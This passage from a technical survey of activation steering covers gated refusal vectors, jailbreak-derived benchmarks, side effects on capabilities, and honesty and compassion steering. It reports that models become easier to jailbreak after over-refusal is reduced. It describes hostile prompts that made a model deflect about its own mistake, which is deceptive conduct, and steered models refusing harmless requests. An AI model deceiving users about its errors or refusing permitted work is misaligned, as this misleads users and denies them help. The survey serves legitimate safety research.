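In the smallest Llama model, CAST gave exactly the same refusal rates as adding the vector everywhere, which suggests that the gate opened for every prompt. In the 3B model, the gate seems to have stayed closed for many prompts that should have opened it. Under the rule against sexual content, that model refused only 9.8% of the relevant prompts.

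Kasliwal and colleagues propose a rival method, so they have an interest in showing CAST's weaknesses. Their method trains two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, while changing only a small share of the weights. It then adds the difference between the copies' weights to the original model. This change is made once, so the server needs no extra software for steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edited model refused 83.6% of crime prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones. The rule against legal opinions was much harder to enforce. Refusals of legal prompts rose from 4.4% to only 42.6%, while refusals of harmless prompts reached 6.2%. They attribute such results to the model, which separates permitted and forbidden requests less clearly in law and health than in crime.

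### AlphaSteer and AdaSteer

CAST's gate is either open or closed, so a prompt that barely crosses the threshold gets the full push toward refusal. Two newer methods calculate a different push for each prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix, Δ:

h′ = h + λ × Δh

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. To get near zero for harmless prompts, they use the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which those activations have no component. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the third is always 0 for harmless prompts. A matrix that uses only the third number then turns every harmless activation into zero. If the third number is usually about 2 for harmful prompts, the matrix can halve that number and multiply the refusal vector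 by the result. A harmful prompt with a third number of 2 then gets the full vector, and one with 1.5 gets three-quarters of it.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and harmless prompts use nearly every direction at least a little. The software therefore treats the directions they use least as if they were unused, so the protection is approximate. It also covers only prompts that resemble the harmless examples used to find those directions.

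AdaSteer adds two vectors and adjusts the strength of each to the prompt. The first pushes toward refusal and comes from the difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. The second counteracts the first when a prompt looks harmless, and comes from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts that the model answers. Two linear formulas, fitted in advance, calculate the strengths from the prompt's position along each direction.

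### PatchBench: harmful prompts and their harmless neighbors

All these methods aim to stop harmful answers without affecting other requests. Ordinary harmless prompts test this poorly, because mistakes are most likely on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such prompts. The paper evaluates steering methods but calls them "activation patching", a term other researchers often use for copying activations from one run of a model into another.

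The test cases come from 15,314 prompts in public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to get harmful answers from a model despite its safety training. Eight open models responded to these prompts, and their answers were searched for usable harmful help. A learned judge called WildGuard narrowed down the answers, another model ranked them by harmfulness, and people chose the final 50 failures for each model. Every test case is therefore a request that the model has answered when it should have refused.

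For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful request but change its wording, language, spelling or punctuation. Five have the same structure as the original but ask for something harmless, and five use its dangerous words in a harmless question. A good method should make the model refuse the original and the 19 harmful variations but answer the ten harmless prompts.

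The first number in each table cell is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless neighbors not refused. The last row gives the average percentage-point change for the first four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | No steering | Vector everywhere | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
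| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |
| Average change on MMLU | – | −16.5 | −1.3 | −6.0 | −7.0 |

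On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%, but it also raised refusals of similar but harmless prompts from 2.9% to 29.2%. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so a company that tested the steered model on MMLU alone would miss this side effect.

The refusal rates also allow a rough estimate of how often the gate opened, because in this test CAST used the same refusal vector at the same strength as the version without a gate. Llama refused 2.9% of harmless neighbors unsteered and 52.2% with the vector always on. CAST's rate of 29.2% is a little more than halfway between them. If the prompts that opened the gate were typical, it opened for about 53% of harmless neighbors and, by the same calculation, 88% of harmful prompts. The gate was therefore much worse at telling these groups apart than the refusal rates suggest, and many harmless prompts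 got an answer only because the refusal vector does not always cause a refusal.

With CAST, most of the harmless prompts that Llama refused shared the structure of a harmful prompt, while most of those that Gemma refused shared a harmful prompt's words. AlphaSteer's mistaken refusals on Llama also came mostly from shared structure.

AlphaSteer did best on Qwen, where it refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and allowed 94.2% of harmless neighbors. AdaSteer did best on Gemma. However, neither was reliably better than CAST on other kinds of prompts. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer does not reduce general ability, but in this test it lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma, possibly because MMLU questions, which came with five worked examples, look different from the instructions used to find the unused directions.

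The order changed on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. AlphaSteer caused the most unnecessary refusals of the four methods, and the vector without a gate caused hardly more than CAST. That vector made the model refuse only 62.5% of harmful prompts, so its chosen strength was probably too low to cause many refusals, whether necessary or not. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on a large one.

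PatchBench's prompts are much harder to classify than a typical company's traffic, so unnecessary refusals would usually be less common in practice. But the benchmark counts any answer to a harmless neighboring prompt as a success, even if the answer is wrong, so steering may have damaged answers more than these figures show.

### When the gate opens for math problems

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found much worse side effects on ordinary questions. They ran CAST's grid search on the same Llama 3.1 8B model, and the resulting gate opened for many math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. CAST also reduced Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 82.9% to 1.1%.

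These results are compatible with the tiny fall in MMLU scores. The grid search finds a gate that separates two groups of training prompts, and that gate may open or stay closed for a prompt unlike either group. Canesse and colleagues used different harmful prompts and obtained a different gate, which apparently stayed closed for most MMLU questions. An operator should therefore test a gate on a sample of its customers' requests, including routine ones unrelated to the rule. AdaSteer has a similar weakness. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, it barely affected Llama's accuracy on GSM8K but reduced Qwen's to 7.4%.

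Kwon and colleagues propose a gate that compares the prompt's activations with the refusal vector itself. The gate averages the cosine similarity over all layers and triggers steering if the average is positive. On Llama, it triggered steering for 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 74.3%. Using a single layer made the gate much less reliable on Qwen, where it triggered steering for almost every prompt.

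This gate solves a different problem from the bank's, because it opens when the model is already inclined to refuse. Kwon and colleagues use it mainly to improve refusals, by steering the model first to decline and then to explain why and suggest something safe. On Llama, the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but so did the share of alternatives that contained unsafe content, from 8.6% to 18.0%. The method did not make the model refuse more often. It would be a poor way to enforce a ban on legal advice, since a typical model has little inclination to refuse legal questions.

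### A classifier with a fixed refusal

A simpler system uses a separate classifier to check the request or the answer. If the classifier flags either one, the software shows a fixed message such as "I can't help with legal questions". A later section covers classifiers in a commercial product.

CAST's gate is also a classifier, so the two systems differ mainly in what happens after a prompt is flagged. A fixed message always appears, while a refusal vector only makes a refusal likely. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, Danube 3 refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts even with the vector always on, so a perfect gate would not have made it refuse the other 22.9%.

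According to the estimates for Llama in PatchBench, if the same gate had triggered a fixed refusal message instead of steering, the model would have refused about 92% of harmful prompts, up from 81.5%. It would also have refused about 55% of the harmless neighbors, up from 29.2%, because every false alarm would become a refusal. A fixed message therefore needs a more accurate classifier.

A separate classifier may well be more accurate, because it can be a whole model trained for the task, while CAST's gate compares one activation with one direction. A classifier can also check the finished answer, so it could catch a letter to a landlord that turned into legal advice. Customers of closed models can use one too. But CAST's gate adds almost no computation, and an operator can build one in about an hour. Steering also lets the model generate its own refusal, though Kwon and colleagues found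 that steered models often repeated the same short refusals.

CAST still needs a direct comparison, on the same prompts, with a separate classifier that triggers a fixed refusal. Lee, Canesse, Kwon, Kasliwal and their colleagues compared it mainly with prompting and with other ways of changing the model. PatchBench comes close to the missing comparison, because Canesse and colleagues kept only answers that WildGuard had judged unsafe. A WildGuard filter would therefore have blocked all 400 original failures. However, this result follows from how the answers were selected, and it does not show how many harmful answers WildGuard missed or how many harmless ones it would have blocked.

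### Steering to reduce over-refusal

Steering can also make a model refuse less. Many safety-trained models decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé tested five ways to correct this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Partial orthogonalization, one of the more balanced methods, uses two directions. The first is the difference between the model's activations on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on ordinary harmless requests. The second is the difference between its activations on harmful requests and on ordinary harmless requests. The method subtracts from the first direction the part it shares with the second, so that the remainder should affect only mistaken refusals, and then removes that remainder from the model's activations.

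The table shows the results before and after steering. The first column is the share of requests the model answered from OR-Bench, a difficult benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other columns are a learned judge's safety scores for the model's answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same kind of request with a jailbreak |
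|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Steering greatly reduced over-refusal and hardly affected safety on plain harmful requests. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed about the same. But every model became easier to jailbreak, even when the method explicitly used training examples or the second direction to preserve proper refusals. The other four methods had the same weakness, and the ones that reduced over-refusal most tended to weaken resistance to jailbreaks most.

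Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the activations and found that adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved its activations toward those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests therefore does the same for jailbroken harmful ones. This could also be a problem for CAST, since a gate that uses those activations may misclassify a jailbroken request as harmless. Including jailbreaks among the training examples may help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new attacks.

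## What a steering vector changes besides its target

Weaker resistance to jailbreaks is one example of a wider problem. A vector built for one behavior usually changes others, including some the operator would not think to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by steering three open models toward one behavior at a time and scoring their answers on 67 behaviors, from empathy and use of analogies to strictness in refusing risky requests.

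### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues built a difference-in-means vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its own behavior, which left 52 vectors for Gemma 3 4B, 52 for Gemma 3 12B and 47 for Qwen2.5 7B. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, toward and away from the behavior, at which the text did not break down. They tried five strengths within that range on 96 prompts and sampled four answers at each strength. The prompts included coding tasks, complaints from angry customers and requests that might be harmful, because a change in refusals can show up only on prompts that a model might refuse.

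A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored nearly every behavior from 1 to 4. For each prompt and each behavior, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the different strengths. The average slope of those lines is one entry in the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for every steered behavior and a column for every measured one. To compare vectors with different ranges, they multiplied each slope by the width of the range:

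Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ × Mᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the average slope of the score for behavior j when the vector for behavior i steers the model, and wᵢ is the width of that vector's range of strengths. Suppose an empathy vector's strength runs from −0.05 to 0.05, and the score for brevity falls from 2.6 to 2.1 over that range. The slope is −5 and the width is 0.1, so the total change is −5 × 0.1 = −0.5 points.

With more than 3,000 pairs to test per model, the usual 5% threshold would produce over 150 false findings by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold that keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%, and they set every entry that missed it to zero. They also rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, and the effects ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small check, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007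 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

Steering one behavior changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but a few effects were large. In the smallest model, a vector for giving clear explanations of policies raised "initiative", the habit of offering unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

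The count overstates how many separate things go wrong. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. The model becomes either more expansive (more examples, scaffolding and initiative) or terser. An operator whose vector makes answers wordier would therefore see a dozen side effects that are largely one change. But about half of the significant effects barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, and in the Gemma models most of the effect on core safety behaviors was not part of it.

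The scores also depend on the language model used as the judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on a subset, but both models could make the same mistakes. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 important behaviors without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's rankings matched the judge's well enough to meet the study's standard on only four of those behaviors.

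*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) reports milder side effects in summarization. It steered 13 models for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and found that a vector for one property generally did not change the other three. The exception was that steering for toxicity also made summaries more negative, though steering for negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. However, the study covers only four properties, and summarization gives a model little occasion to refuse, take initiative or admit uncertainty.

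### Why comparing vectors is not enough

The larger study found many one-way links like the one between toxicity and sentiment. Among pairs of behaviors that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two steering vectors have similar effects, though it is commonly used as one. The similarity of A to B always equals the similarity of B to A, so it cannot predict when the two vectors will affect each other's target behaviors in opposite directions. Ong and colleagues found that plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Changes in refusal may be the side effect that operators worry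 about most, and a vector's low similarity to the refusal vector was no evidence that it would leave refusals unchanged.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,176 measurements on four models. Similarity correlated weakly (0.29) with the direction and size of a side effect taken together, and almost not at all (0.04) with its size alone.

### Forecasting a side effect

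Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast, which needs access to the model's internals but no steering. They first collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers and record the activations at the layer where they would steer and at another layer four or five further on. From these they learn two things. One is a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The other is a probe for each behavior, a list of weights r that estimates the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast combines them:

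predicted Mᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Suppose the steering vector vᵢ is (1, 0) and W maps it to (0.5, −1) at the later layer. If the probe for behavior j is (0.2, 0.4), the forecast is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so steering with vᵢ should suppress j. The forecast for how steering j affects i uses j's vector and i's probe, so it can have a different sign.

For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The method's predictions are useful, but cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on the same kind of test, a difference within the margin of error. The method's clearer advantages are that it ranks a vector's side effects better and covers behaviors for which no working steering vector exists.

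The forecast is much worse at predicting which effects will be large. The flagged tenth of pairs contained only 18% to 23% of the largest effects, and flagging half of all pairs raised this to between 62% and 69%. Effect size depended mostly on the behavior being measured, since some behaviors change easily under almost any vector. A list of those behaviors from earlier steering experiments was a more reliable guide to large effects than the forecast.

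### Entangled safety behaviors

The side effects matter most when both the target and the bystander concern safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark originally called SteeringControl, tested five steering methods on three models. The vectors aimed to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias, and the researchers measured the effect of each on other safety-related behaviors across 18 datasets. They call the unintended change entanglement:

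E = √[(1/n) × Σ (steered score − original score)²]

The sum runs over the n datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from canceling, so a gain of 10 points on one dataset and a loss of 10 on another give an entanglement of 10, not 0.

Social behaviors, including sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucinations shifted the models' political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Steering for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals.

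Siu and colleagues tested two ways to limit these side effects. The simpler one discards any steering setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other, the gate from conditional steering (CAST), kept most of the benefit of unfiltered steering with less entanglement, except on bias, where it applied steering to too many ordinary prompts. Even with the gate, Llama 3.1 8B became far more biased when steered not to contradict its source text.

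### Too much strength weakens the effect

Increasing the steering strength may not fix a small effect, and it can make the answer worse. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried strengths from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The target behavior became more pronounced at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength, then faded, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A few formatting behaviors, however, benefited from stronger steering.

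Success also depended on the kind of behavior. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the target, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Curie's life. The steered answers were also much less relevant, scoring 44.0 on average compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. That average covers all the trials, so it may include steering strengths well past the peak. Their choice to steer only at layer 15 is probably not the main problem, because Raj searched the same model for the best layers and settled on layers 12 to 16.

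Bas and Novak found no correlation between how well a steering vector worked and how far apart its positive and negative examples were. Using more examples did help. In the case they show, a vegan persona, a larger set of examples allowed stronger steering before output quality collapsed.

Braun and colleagues saw the collapse happen in two stages. As steering strength rose, the models first invented facts that suited the target, then began repeating words associated with it. The first stage is more dangerous for an operator because the text still reads well. A fluency check would catch the repetition but could easily pass a summary that reports good news missing from the original article. Larger models degraded less at high strengths.

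### A budget for lost capability

If every vector has side effects, an operator can decide in advance how much damage to accept. Raj turned this into a procedure and tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and acceptance of correction, up and down in each model, which gave 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction.

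For each combination, Raj chose the layer that gave the most control over the behavior, then tried several strengths. Three multiple-choice tests served as the protected capabilities: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The budget ε is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points. A strength α fits the budget if

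C(α) = min over k of Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

where Lₖ(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test k. Using the lower end makes the rule cautious. If MMLU accuracy falls by 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +0.5, the setting breaks a one-point budget but fits a three-point one. Among the strengths that fit, Raj took the one with the largest effect on the behavior, or no steering at all if nothing useful fit.

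Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. The setting passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the behavioral effect was above zero and all three capability tests stayed within the budget again. A setting that failed could not be adjusted and tried again.

| Budget | Combinations with a usable setting | Passed on new data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
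| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the tightest budget, the effect on behavior held up in 23 of the 24 settings, but only nine stayed within one point on the capability tests. Across all the frozen settings, the effect averaged about 12 percentage points on both the old and new data. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the learned directions were responsible.

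Some of the failures at the one-point limit probably reflect the size of the tests, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 60 of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same, but the interval for the change extends to about one point below zero. A harmless setting could therefore pass or fail by luck. Four times as many questions would halve that margin. Choosing the strongest setting that passes adds to the problem, because it favors settings that happened to look good on the first set of questions. An operator who skipped the second set would have approved all 24.

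### What the budget left unprotected

Raj also ran the three-point settings on tests not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. The math test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, meaning the models became worse at predicting it.

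This looks inconsistent with SteeringSafety, where reasoning was the most robust ability, with entanglement below 2%. The test format may explain the discrepancy. Siu and colleagues measured reasoning with multiple-choice questions, the format also used in Raj's budget, and a model can answer these with one correct choice. A math solution takes many steps, and an error in any of them can make the result wrong.

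The effect on behavior also changed when the models wrote freely. Raj had measured it by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. For the written answers, a judge scored each behavior from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, which averaged 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. Steering against refusal lowered its average from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward it also lowered the average slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose by about the same amount in both directions. With 24 prompts per behavior for each model, the small differences may be noise, but there was no sign of the stronger refusals expected from the multiple-choice results.

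When Raj steered Llama 3.1 8B away from refusal, the model was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on seven of 24 prompts. A test that measures only the probabilities of two answers cannot detect this failure to stop.

### Steering compared with prompting

The side effects would be easier to accept if steering controlled behavior better than a written instruction does. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which two Gemma 2 models had to work into their answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F), and the total was the harmonic mean:

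score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets a total of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three scores makes the total zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept at the expense of the answer. Prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second. The only steering method competitive with them was a trained vector that Wu and colleagues had developed themselves.

Vectors from sparse autoencoders did poorly. These networks break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once, and each feature supplies a possible steering direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later showed in *Steering LLMs?* that the results depend heavily on how one picks the feature. When they used labeled examples to choose it, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, on the same benchmark. This strengthens the case for sparse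 autoencoders more than the case for steering, since prompting had outperformed fine-tuning too.

Newer steering methods still involve a trade-off between concept strength and side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 of them with prompting and fine-tuning on the same two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but all of those had larger side effects overall. Methods that learned their intervention by training generally offered a better trade-off than methods that averaged activations. An all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's learned-strength method raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale.

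These benchmarks test whether a model can express something on request. Many of an operator's rules are prohibitions, so the results are only indirect evidence about enforcing limits. But prompting also beat steering in the Taboo experiment, where the rule was a ban. The case for steering is stronger when it supplements a prompt. Braun and colleagues got the best balance of control and quality by combining an instruction with moderate steering, and the steering could be weaker than when it was used alone.

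### Certifying a steered model

An operator who wants to certify that a steered model is fit for customers has to test it as if it were a new model, because results for the original model do not carry over. The certificate then covers one combination of model, vector, layer and strength, and it may not hold for every language customers use. When Yang and colleagues tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often survived, but fluency and relevance declined more than in English.

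Defenders of steering can reply that forecasts and budgets make these side effects manageable. Side effects follow patterns, so an operator can use a forecast to decide where to look for them, and a budget sets a limit on damage that each setting either passes or fails. This reply has considerable merit. Raj's procedure worked as a certification test should, rejecting 15 of 55 settings that had looked acceptable at three points.

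The forecast is of limited help for a single vector, though, because measuring one vector's side effects takes little computing time. Ong and colleagues used 1,920 answers per vector, and their reported computing times work out to about three hours on a single graphics processor, including the judge's scoring. An operator with one vector to certify should run the test. A forecast makes more sense for choosing among hundreds of candidate vectors, but operators should not use it to decide which tests to skip, since most of the largest effects lay outside the tenth of pairs it flagged.

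A budget is more useful, but it covers only the tests in it. Adding tests, such as math problems, long written answers and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as in PatchBench, would cover more side effects but make the budget harder to meet. With a budget of three points, 80% of Raj's settings stayed within it on all three capability tests. If every further test were equally hard and independent of the rest, only about 48% would stay within it on ten. The operator would have to steer more gently, accept a looser budget or give up on some vectors. Masks have side effects too, since they distort the content of an answer, but an operator can use the model's probabilities to calculate how strongly a mask intervenes at each step, and there is no equally exact measure for a vector.

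For a rule about tone or length, a budget with a broad set of tests and a fresh set of questions is probably good enough, because the remaining errors do little harm. A safety rule needs more testing, because the cross-effect matrix and the budgets both describe averages over prompts that the researchers chose, and a user who wants weapons instructions will look for the prompt on which the steered model does worst. Ong and colleagues note that their prompts do not measure resistance to jailbreaks, and Raj warns against treating the budgets as guarantees of safe deployment. The operator would also have to try the same jailbreaks on the steered model and the original and compare the results, even if the vector has nothing to do with safety.

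## Keeping activations within a learned range during a conversation

A rule such as "stay honest" or "do not become dismissive" cannot be written as a grammar, and a model may break it gradually over many turns. Adding a fixed vector can counter the bad behavior at every token, but it changes the activations by the same amount even when nothing is wrong. Several newer methods instead learn the range of activations that accompany good behavior and correct an activation only when it leaves that range. One of them has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee applies to activations and ensures much less about the text than it seems to.

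### Correcting an activation that falls too low

The simpler methods use a unit vector v that separates good behavior from bad. At every token, the software computes the projection of the activation h onto v, ρ = h·v, and compares it with a threshold m. If ρ is below m, the software adds a multiple of v to raise it; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. Conditional activation steering (CAST) also uses a threshold, but applies it once per answer rather than at every token.

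They differ in how far they move a low activation:

cap: h′ = h + (m − ρ) × v

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) × v

target: h′ = h + (s − ρ) × v

Capping raises the projection exactly to the threshold. Mirroring moves it past the threshold, and at α = 1 it ends up as far above the threshold as it was below. The target method gives every low activation the same projection, s.

Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6), the threshold is 5 and an activation is (1, 2). Its projection onto v is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, which is 3 below the threshold. Capping adds 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8) to the activation. This gives (3.4, 3.8), which has a projection of 5. The table shows what each method does to this activation and two others, with an always-on vector for comparison.

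| Projection before | Always-on vector of length 4 | Cap | Mirror, α = 1 | Target, s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 4.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The middle row, where the activation is just below the threshold, matters most for side effects. Capping and mirroring hardly move this activation, but the target method moves it all the way to 9. A badly placed threshold therefore does more damage with the target method.

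### Honesty and compassion under hostile instructions

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the mirror and target methods with an always-on vector in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The experiments used hostile system prompts, instructions the model reads before the conversation starts, to produce bad behavior. In the honesty test, the prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. In the compassion test, the prompt instructed the model to be dismissive toward users who wrote about emotional problems.

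For each behavior, they had the model respond both well and badly to 50 situations. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate the average activations of the good and bad answers. The classifier's weights determined the direction, and its decision boundary the threshold. A learned judge scored new answers from 0 to 100 for the behavior and, separately, for coherence. The table shows these results and MMLU accuracy for Llama.

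| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2% | 81 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Always-on vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

All three methods recovered most of the lost compassion and more than half of the lost honesty, but none made the model as honest as it was with a good prompt. The mirror method's average honesty score falls between 60 and 75, the range for partial disclosure on the judge's scale. On Qwen, the always-on vector reached 80 for honesty and 71 for compassion, the target method reached 66 and 77, and the mirror method reached 54 and 78.

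The threshold methods did not consistently improve behavior more than the always-on vector. The main reason to use them is to reduce side effects. The mirror method clearly did so, but the target method did not always. Steering for honesty with the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points, more than the always-on vector did. Herbster and colleagues attributed this to the threshold. In Llama, ordinary text that is neither honest nor dishonest often has a projection below the honesty threshold, so the method applied steering to exam questions that didn't need it. CAST's gate similarly opened for math problems when it should have stayed closed.

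The chosen strengths were also large. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the mean projection of honest answers. The standard deviation was calculated from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, but the corrected activations still landed well beyond the range they were meant to return to. The mirror method used α = 4, which moves an activation from below the threshold to seven times as far above it.

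The scores in the table come from steering every token, including those of the hostile prompt, and much of the benefit came from steering the prompt. Steering only the answer's tokens gave Llama an honesty score of 42 with either threshold method. Steering the prompt's tokens probably weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to answer. An operator who steers only the answer can expect a much smaller effect.

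### Five and ten turns later

In longer conversations, a second copy of the model played the user. The honesty test had 20 conversations of five turns, and in each turn the user asked about another part of the mistake. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns with a distressed user. All three methods maintained the behavior to the end. But with the always-on vector, coherence in the compassion test declined from turn to turn, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Answers were least repetitive with the mirror method, and the target method fell in between. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* lists two kinds of collapse under steering, repetition and answers that break off early.

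This is good evidence that selective correction stays usable for longer. The added computation was too small to measure when the model wrote one answer at a time. But the hostile prompt was present from the first turn, so although the test shows that a correction lasts, it doesn't show that it can stop a gradual decline.

### Activation capping and the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the decline. They asked three open models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a demon, and recorded the average activation for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. An activation's projection onto this axis is high when the model is acting as its usual helpful self and low when it has slipped into another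 character.

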